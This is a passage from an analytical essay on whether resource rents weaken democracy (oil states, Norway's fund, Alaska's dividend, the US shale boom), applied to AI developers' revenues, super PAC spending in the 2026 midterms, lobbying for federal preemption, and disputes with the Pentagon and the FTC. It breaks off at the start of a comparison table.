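In a 1970 study of Iran, Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the money must go straight to the state, and that only a few people produce it while everyone else shares it out or spends it. Oil fits this description well. Coffee does not, because many people grow it, it earns little rent and the money goes first to private growers. In the same book as Beblawi, Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with enough oil income would tax its people lightly or not at all, and that they would then demand less from it.

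Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, breaks the argument into steps, starting with tax. Suppose a government spends $20bn a year and raises all of it from taxes. If a fifth of the taxpayers refuse to pay, it loses $4bn, a fifth of its budget, and will probably have to bargain with them. If oil brings in $15bn, it needs only $5bn from taxes, and the same refusal costs it $1bn, a twentieth of its budget. Many historians think parliaments in England and France gained power because kings needed consent to new taxes, but a ruler with enough oil money does not need that consent.

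A ruler with oil revenue can spend some of it on public jobs, subsidies and contracts. People whose income depends on the state have a good reason not to organise against it. According to research by Jill Crystal that Ross cites, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after oil was discovered. Oil money also pays for soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

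John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, disputed the step about tax, arguing that heavy taxes there had often caused revolts but had not led to demands for democracy. Paying for security has not always kept rulers in power. An oil state needs few workers, but they can stop its income by striking. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military and still lost power in 1979, after strikes by oil workers had cut off most of the country's exports.

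### Does oil keep countries from becoming democratic?

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 by checking whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the country's earlier score. Countries that relied more on fuel exports became less democratic or made less progress towards democracy. In Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports equalled about 45% of GDP, and the model implies that this alone lowered their scores by 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not.

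Oil did much more harm in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect on a country of 20 million people that discovered oil and began exporting $10bn of it a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years if its income had been $800 a person, but by only 0.16 if its income had been $8,000.

His evidence for the individual steps is thinner. Governments that relied more on personal and business taxes were more democratic the next year, but the link disappeared within two or three years. Adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. Even if these reductions can be summed, they account for less than a third of the effect.

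Ross's main result has two weaknesses. Much of the world's oil is in countries that were already monarchies, and the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% when he controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula. He also reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with itself over time, because comparisons between countries can mislead. A country's history might have produced both a dictatorship and a weak economy in which oil makes up a large share, and oil would then appear to have caused the dictatorship. Using data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in eight of them, the two rose together in 19, and the other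 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical tests on a larger set of countries also found no resource curse, the harm that resource wealth may do to a country's politics or economy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Few countries had much oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the early profit. By one estimate, governments' share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If the profit on a barrel also quadrupled, as the price did in 1973–74, a government's income per barrel rose almost eightfold.

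The table gives the yearly chance that a country would become a democracy. The oil groups are countries that produced more than $100 or $500 of oil per person a year.

| Period | Below $100 of oil per person | Above $100 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the rates for 1981–2002, a country with little or no oil had a 56% chance of becoming a democracy during those 22 years. The chance was 29% for a country with more than $100 of oil per person and 15% for one with more than $500.

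Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo mostly compared oil countries with their own past. On average these countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, so oil seemed harmless. But countries without oil were becoming democratic much faster, which this comparison did not show.

The timing fits the nationalisations, but Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove the connection without better data on when each government took control. The price shocks came in the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of owning the oil from the effect of having far more money. Andersen and Ross also tried several dates for the change, and the harm was statistically significant only for dates of 1982 or later. They estimate a modest effect, with oil explaining about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

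Oil's political effects have varied by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

The claim that survives the exchange is narrower than Ross's original one. Since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still says there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found no average effect on democracies.

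### Norway's fund

Norway relied on oil more than some Middle Eastern countries. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports equalled 13.5% of GDP in 1995, compared with 12% for Iran in 1983. But its cabinet had answered to parliament since 1884, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913, long before companies found its first large oilfield in 1969. By then, its citizens also paid high taxes and expected good public services in return.

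Norway's government takes most of the profit from the country's oil, through a 78% tax rate and its own stakes in the fields. In 1990 parliament set up a fund to save the money, and the first deposit followed in 1996. All the state's net oil income goes into the fund, which invests only abroad. Money can be withdrawn only through the annual budget that parliament passes. Since 2001 a guideline has limited withdrawals, averaged over several years, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The limit was 4% of the fund's value at first and has been 3% since 2017. Governments can take more in a recession and should take less in a boom.

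Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) by the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK. That is about $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). Withdrawing 3% a year would give the government about 660 billion kroner, or nearly 120,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Withdrawals have recently paid for about a quarter of the state budget, so the government still needs taxpayers for most of the rest.

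The value of Norway's sovereign wealth fund now depends more on its investments than on new oil money. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund received 80 billion kroner after management costs, according to EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026). That quarter, the stronger krone reduced the fund's value by 472 billion kroner.

The 3% limit is a political agreement, not a law, so any majority in parliament could drop it. It has lasted through several changes of government because the main parties have kept supporting it. The fund publishes its value and its investments, so voters and journalists can easily see a breach. The oil industry has kept some influence, though. In 2020, when the pandemic had cut the price of oil, parliament gave companies more generous temporary tax relief than the government had proposed, after lobbying by the industry and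 its unions.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's state government owns the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies discovered North America's largest oilfield in 1968. The next year the state sold drilling rights there for $900m, and the legislature spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

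The governor, Jay Hammond, wanted all Alaskans to have a personal reason to protect the fund, and in 1982 the state began paying each resident a yearly dividend. The formula in state law adds up the fund's earnings over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of the result among the people who qualify. If the fund earned $22bn over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,850.

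Hammond's plan protected the fund better than it protected the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But in 2016, after the price of oil collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could, because the legislature has to approve the dividend every year, whatever the formula says. Since 2018 a law has let the legislature withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, for both the dividend and public services. In 2025 the formula would have paid about $3,800, but the legislature paid $1,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but after adjusting for inflation it was worth more than three times as much as the 2025 dividend.

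Parts of the rentier theory describe Alaska well. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, and the Permanent Fund now supplies more than half of the money that the legislature can spend freely. Residents therefore notice a cut to the dividend the fund pays them much more than a cut to a school budget. In 2007 the head of VECO, an oil services company, pleaded guilty to bribing state legislators who had been deciding on a new oil tax, and the legislature raised the tax later that year. Federal prosecutors and Alaska's courts and voters could all act against the people who controlled or wanted the money. The state government could not have used that money to end elections, since Alaska is part of a larger democracy.

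### The American shale boom

The closest thing to an experiment on oil money within a democracy began in Texas in about 2003. Drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which breaks up rock with high-pressure fluid, and could now make money from oil and gas trapped in shale. Geologists had mapped the shale decades earlier, so whether a place got a boom depended mostly on what lay under it. American landowners often own the minerals under their land, and much of the money went to private individuals. At the height of the rush in Louisiana, companies paid as much as $30,000 an acre for the right to drill, plus a quarter of the value of the gas. At that price, the owner of a square mile would have received $19.2m before a well had produced anything.

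Most of the money from oil and gas production left the area. Feyrer, Mansur and Sacerdote estimate in *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks* that each $1m of production generated $66,000 in wages and $61,000 in royalties within the same county.

*Voter Preferences and Political Change* (Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan, 2016) compares elections before and after the shale boom in seven states, from 1996 to 2012. In an average shale district, the Republican share of the vote for the House of Representatives rose by 3.2 percentage points. All of the change came in Democratic-held districts, where the Republican share rose by 4.5 points and the chance that the Democrat would lose the seat rose by almost 23 points. The paper links the boom to 17 seats that moved from Democrats to Republicans.

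Fedaseyeu and colleagues also measured how members of Congress voted, using scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group that rates members from 0 to 100. After a boom, the average score of a district's representative fell by about 14 points. But when they followed the same person over time, the score fell by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. Almost all of the change came from voters replacing one politician with another. Democrats who voted more conservatively were no more likely to keep their seats. In the railroad votes of the 1880s, members' general positions had also mattered more than local economic facts.

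The new representatives also voted more conservatively on issues unrelated to energy, and scores from the American Civil Liberties Union fell by about 15 points. The landowners and workers who gained from drilling may have cared mainly about drilling, but the people they elected held Republican positions on other issues too.

Drilling may also have followed Republican politics rather than the reverse, because friendly officials could have attracted drillers. Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018), in *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, criticise an earlier version of the Fedaseyeu study on these grounds. The 2016 version addresses this concern by predicting how much drilling each place would get from the amount of shale beneath it, which no politician could change. The results were similar, though some were no longer statistically significant.

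Cooper and colleagues also used geology, comparing neighbouring House districts on either side of the edge of the Marcellus Shale, a formation in the north-eastern United States, before and after drilling began there. Representatives from the shale side became 15–20 percentage points less likely to vote for the environmental position, and their districts became 26–35 points more likely to elect a Republican, relative to their neighbours. The comparison covers only districts along one border, so the sample is small. The period after drilling began was also around the 2010 election, a very good one for Republicans, which may have swung rural shale districts more than others. Still, two different methods gave the same direction of change and the same main cause, the election of new representatives.

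Some voters changed sides, and others stopped voting. In exit polls, people in areas with more drilling were more likely to vote Republican than others who gave the same party affiliation. Sances and You, in *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*, compared individual voters and donors in areas with and without drilling, before and after the boom. Turnout in presidential elections fell by one to two percentage points in drilling areas, and by as much as ten points among the most liberal voters. In the seven states with the most drilling, donations to Republican candidates rose by about 20% and donations to Democrats fell by about as much. Sances and You suggest that turnout fell because fewer people stayed in education and elections became less competitive.

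Their explanation seems to conflict with Fedaseyeu and colleagues, who found that more candidates ran after a boom. Both could be right. The extra candidates ran in districts that Democrats held, and later elections there may have been less close once a Republican had won the seat.

The boom gave the drilling industry more allies in Congress, but it still had to bargain. A federal law had banned most exports of crude oil since the 1970s, which kept American prices below world prices. Congress lifted the ban in December 2015, but Democrats agreed only in return for environmental measures and tax credits for renewable energy. Texas and Oklahoma stopped towns from banning fracking. New York, however, banned it statewide in 2014, even though part of the Marcellus Shale lies under the state.

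### Who received the money, and when

Local oil money has had a different effect where governments control it. Fedaseyeu and colleagues cite research on Brazil, where oil booms increased patronage and helped local politicians win re-election. In Colombia, higher oil prices reduced competition in oil-producing areas and helped legislators with links to right-wing paramilitary groups. In the American shale districts, the money went mostly to companies, landowners and workers, and many politicians lost their seats. Private owners can use their money to influence politicians, as the Texas oilmen did for decades, but they can't use it to pay the police or replace taxes.

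The timing of the money also seems to matter. Norway's governments had to keep collecting taxes and winning elections while oil income grew, so people who could object to misuse of the money already had votes, unions and newspapers. In much of the Gulf, oil money arrived before parliaments had any control over taxes. It is hard to know whether Norway succeeded more because of its institutions or because it was already fairly rich, since rich countries usually had such institutions too. Ross's estimates fit either explanation.

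Venezuela is a useful comparison because it was a democracy when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976. But it had been a dictatorship when oil became its main export in the 1920s, and its government had relied heavily on oil money ever since. Elections stayed competitive for more than twenty years after nationalisation. In the winter of 2002–03, much of the state oil company's staff went on strike against President Hugo Chávez. He fired about 18,000 of them and used soldiers and replacement workers to restart production. As oil prices rose over the next decade, he spent much of the company's income on social programmes he controlled, and elections became steadily less fair.

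## AI developers' money and influence, 2023 to December 2026

The owners of AI developers began spending heavily on politics before their companies had earned an ordinary profit, as the promoters of the Central Pacific Railroad had done. Oil governments, by contrast, had steady income before they had to persuade anyone. Investors supplied most of the AI money, hoping for a windfall that only began to appear in 2026.

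### Revenue, losses and compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue was $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6bn in the second, when the company made its first operating profit. Press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn. Quarterly growth was still extremely fast, but it slowed from 147% to 45%.

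The profit came from spending less on computing power for each dollar of sales. In late 2025 Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power. In the second quarter of 2026 it brought in just over $2, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Leaving out items such as staff share awards, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62bn in the first half of the year, about 10% of revenue. It also reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the same six months, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4bn of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that can convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

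Tully counts seven Anthropic compute contracts worth $630bn in total. Anthropic must pay about 70% of that, or $441bn, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $67bn a year. It did have $122bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than any other non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The contracts also raise Anthropic's stake in regulation, because it would still owe these payments on schedule if a rule delayed its sales.

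OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a private company and publishes much less. Its revenue was about $13bn in 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that year that the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of compute over eight years. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and judges that OpenAI is still far from making a profit.

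### Where the heads of AI laboratories rank among tycoons

The Economist compared today's AI leaders with the business magnates of the past 150 years. For each of eleven waves of technology in America, from railways to the internet, it picked the five people who did most to control and spread the technology. It scored each person on wealth, control over the company, and the company's revenue, workforce and market value at their peak. To compare different periods, it measured these against GDP or population at the time. The score for control was subjective, and data on the early tycoons were poor.

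Henry Ford ranked first. He was worth more than 1% of American GDP, and his family owned all of his company, which employed about 0.15% of the population in 1925. John D. Rockefeller was richer, at about 1.5% of GDP, but employed far fewer people. Among living people, Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth, Elon Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg eleventh, none of them mainly because of AI. Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, all ranked in the bottom half.

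The companies of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have few workers, and none of the three controls his company as Ford did. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has a boss. But the ranking compares finished careers with careers that may be near their beginning. It also counts a large workforce as a source of power, though Ford's workers could limit his power by striking. The ranking is better evidence of the three men's personal power today than of their industry's political influence.

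### What cryptocurrency companies did in 2024

The AI industry took its political strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $130m with its affiliates on the 2024 elections. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the group built up a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to allies in both parties. A large fund can influence even legislators it never attacks, because each of them can imagine being next. Zingales made the same point when he compared corporate influence to a Mafia boss's.

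Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It spent about $40m against him, and he lost. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

The industry then got much of what it wanted. In February 2025 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. In July Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which gave companies a legal framework for issuing stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The House also passed a broader bill on crypto markets.

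It is hard to know how much of this Fairshake caused, because President Trump had courted crypto voters and donors in his own campaign, and his appointees dropped the Coinbase case. The industry's election record was also less impressive than it looked. Stand With Crypto, a group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, and 82% of them already had at least a 75% chance of winning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White thinks the industry gives small sums to near-certain winners both to gain their loyalty and to improve its apparent success rate.

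### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC that copied Fairshake's method, launched in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) links its plan to the crypto industry's success. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25m each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25m, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The group wants light regulation and one national standard for AI. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

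Public First set up a rival network a few months later, also with one arm for each party, to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Amodei gave $1m of his own to the super PAC network.

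The contest between the two networks resembles the one between the railroad owners Huntington and Scott in the 1870s. White told WYSU that the networks' contest mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation for its own benefit. That suspicion has some historical support, since the syndicate that attacked the East India Company's monopoly in the 1690s wanted the monopoly for itself. But the rules Anthropic supports would also bind Anthropic, and they usually exempt small developers.

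Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he had given his first $25m personally, but employees complained that the company's leaders were trying to block regulation. In June OpenAI announced that no outside political group spoke for it, and ten days later Brockman told staff that he did not plan to give the second $25m he had promised. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) also reports that a group of OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000 to a third super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation. AI laboratories depend on a small number of highly skilled people, so their employees' objections matter more than those of most workforces.

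AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180m to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is a lot for a small sector. Anthropic's revenue minus its compute costs came to $6bn in the second quarter, so its value added was at most about $24bn a year, or 0.07% of US GDP. Even a sector at 0.1% of GDP has a spending ceiling of only $330m if its money moves the odds by one percentage point. AI donors have already given more than half that sum, a far larger share of what they have at stake than the sugar producers gave in 1985. The donors were probably thinking about the companies' future earnings rather than their current ones.

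### The Bores primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, a Democrat in New York's state assembly, was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

By Sataua's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him before the June 2026 primary, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him. Sledge counts $21.3m from the two networks together, nearly $2m less, possibly because the two counts include different affiliated groups. Other groups also spent money on the race, bringing total outside spending to more than $40m, the most in any House primary that year.

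Bores lost, although his side of the AI industry had spent almost twice as much as the other. Leading the Future gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future had not celebrated. He took this to mean that it knew it had not caused the result.

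According to Fortune (2026), the pro-safety side had spent nearly $28m on the 2026 elections by late June and the pro-industry side $22m, but neither had achieved much across 35 elections. Afterwards the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races.

### November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79m on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Among competitive general elections, the industry spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8m on Darline Graham, the Republican. White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1m. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

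The table shows what the two main networks spent in seven of the closer races, using Sataua's and White's figures.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Graham (R) | none listed | Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | $0.59m for Flint (R) | none listed | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $0.51m for Buckhout (R), in the primary | none listed | Davis (D) |
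| Florida, 25th district | $0.26m for Moskowitz (D) | $0.86m for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | none listed | $0.27m for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th district | none listed | $0.60m against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | none listed | $0.96m for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races in the table, and Public First's side won two of its four. The two networks opposed each other in Florida, where the winning network spent less than a third as much as the other.

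Advertisements funded by AI super PACs were often about subjects other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". If voters chose a candidate because of such an advertisement, the result would be weak evidence of their views on AI.

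Voters gave their views more directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI developers need to train and run their models. Forty-one local measures about them were on the ballot in ten states, and in all but one, voters chose restrictions or bans or otherwise opposed the developments. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five banned all data centres. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

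Some of the measures were only advisory, and a developer that one town rejects can try another. But if enough places refuse, building becomes slower and more expensive. After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

### Did AI decide the midterms?

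Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped shape important races. The best example is Ohio, where Brown ran for the Senate again and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won even though the crypto industry spent more than $64m supporting Husted and opposing Brown, much more than it had spent to defeat Brown in 2024.

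Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. He describes the result as, by some measures, the Democrats' best since Watergate. A swing that large would have beaten many of the Republicans whom AI groups supported, even if those groups had spent nothing. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) quotes a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters could name several factors, and even more gave that answer about government corruption and the cost of living.

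The first reading fits the local results better, and the second fits the congressional ones. The ballot measures were only about data centres, so a result of 40 out of 41 is strong evidence that voters dislike them. The congressional races are weak evidence about AI in either direction.

The election results are also weak evidence about the effect of political money. White reports that crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, spending $74.7m on losers and $28.3m on winners. More than $64m of the losing total went to Ohio, and the groups spent little in almost all the other competitive races. Without Ohio, they spent more on winners than on losers. Ansolabehere and colleagues had found that contributions to candidates rarely changed how members of Congress voted. These results suggest that even very large outside spending can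 fail to change who is elected, at least when voters are moving strongly the other way.

### Lobbying to override state laws

The industry's main request is federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies say that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down and help China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that this has been their most consistent demand. Railroads also came to prefer a single federal commission to hostile state legislatures. The objection is that Congress might remove the state rules without passing serious federal ones, and Public First Action opposes preemption on those terms.

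Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. A second attempt later that year also failed because members of both parties opposed it, according to NOTUS, a political news site. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress to act.

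In early 2026 the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Fiefia criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won his race in June, as Axios reported.

This lobbying costs little compared with elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3m on federal lobbying in 2025, less than the pro-industry groups spent on one Senate candidate in South Carolina. The companies may still have influence despite the failure to get preemption. Congress had also not passed a law regulating the most capable AI models, which suits a company that would rather have no rules. It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from lobbying, since Congress often takes years to regulate a new industry even without lobbying.

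### Government use of AI and the Pentagon dispute

Governments have also become customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200m each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company xAI. Pentagon staff could come to depend on a company's models for work they used to do themselves, which would give the company some of the leverage that a large bank has. Officials can also move into the industry. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he left the Pentagon.

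The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that leverage. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that could endanger national security, and it can shut a company out of defence work. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

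The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation in March, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

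The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, because they all train and update the models they sell.

The government could risk this fight because it had other suppliers. The East India Company likewise fared much worse against ministers in 1698, when a rival could replace it, than in 1781, when none could. The Pentagon's action also shows that a state can use its power against a company for reasons that have little to do with protecting the public. Anthropic was asking for limits on the military, and the California court decided that the government had punished it for doing so.

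### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It had begun investigating possible violations that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

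The FTC used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, just as Roosevelt's government used the existing Sherman Act to sue Standard Oil. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could be expensive and could force the company to change how it designs its models.

The FTC investigated OpenAI even though the Brockmans had given $25m in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, whose appointees run the agency. Standard Oil's reported gift to Roosevelt's 1904 campaign had not protected it either. But an investigation is easier to drop than a court ruling is to reverse, and the FTC had not accused either company it was investigating of breaking the law.

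### Expectations in 2025 and after the midterms

When Leading the Future launched, it threatened a flood of negative advertisements against candidates whose AI policies would "stifle innovation". Brown's defeat the year before made the threat believable. Calvin, who campaigns against the super PAC, told Politico that by the end of the campaign politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of it (*Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, reposted by Encode). Some people on the other side agreed with him. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

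Leading the Future had just over $20m left after the election, and its donors could easily replace what it had spent. The belief that opposing the group would end a career will be harder to restore now that Brown is returning to the Senate.

The results also changed what Congress may do. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from the same state, had already written the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The bill would regulate the most capable models and override some state laws. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that Democrats should not wait for the 2028 presidential election to act.

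Hashim expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and less power to override state laws. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition, because they will have to deal with a Democratic Congress and perhaps a Democratic president. The morning after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and eleven to override a Trump veto.

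## How large a share of output AI developers could take

The AI developers that Congress may regulate in 2027 are still a small part of the economy. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four quarters at that rate would total about $68bn, or roughly 0.2% of US GDP.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 49-fold relative to GDP, or between five and six doublings, to reach 10% of GDP. It grew 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would get there in the first half of 2029. But growth has slowed sharply, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus not to expect comparable rates in future, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If revenue instead doubled relative to GDP every year, it would reach 10% in 2032.

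Investors seem to expect something much smaller. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion would require $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. That would be about 1% of GDP if GDP grew 5% a year in cash terms. By November Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would be 1.3% to 2.3% of GDP.

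### Comparing AI with earlier sectors

Most of Anthropic's revenue goes to its suppliers. In the third quarter it spent $9.86bn, or 58% of its revenue, on computing power and infrastructure, according to Sacra, an investor-research site. Subtracting that spending leaves at most about $28bn a year of value added, or 0.09% of GDP. That share would have to double almost seven times to reach 10%.

| Sector | Date | Share | What the figure measures | Source |
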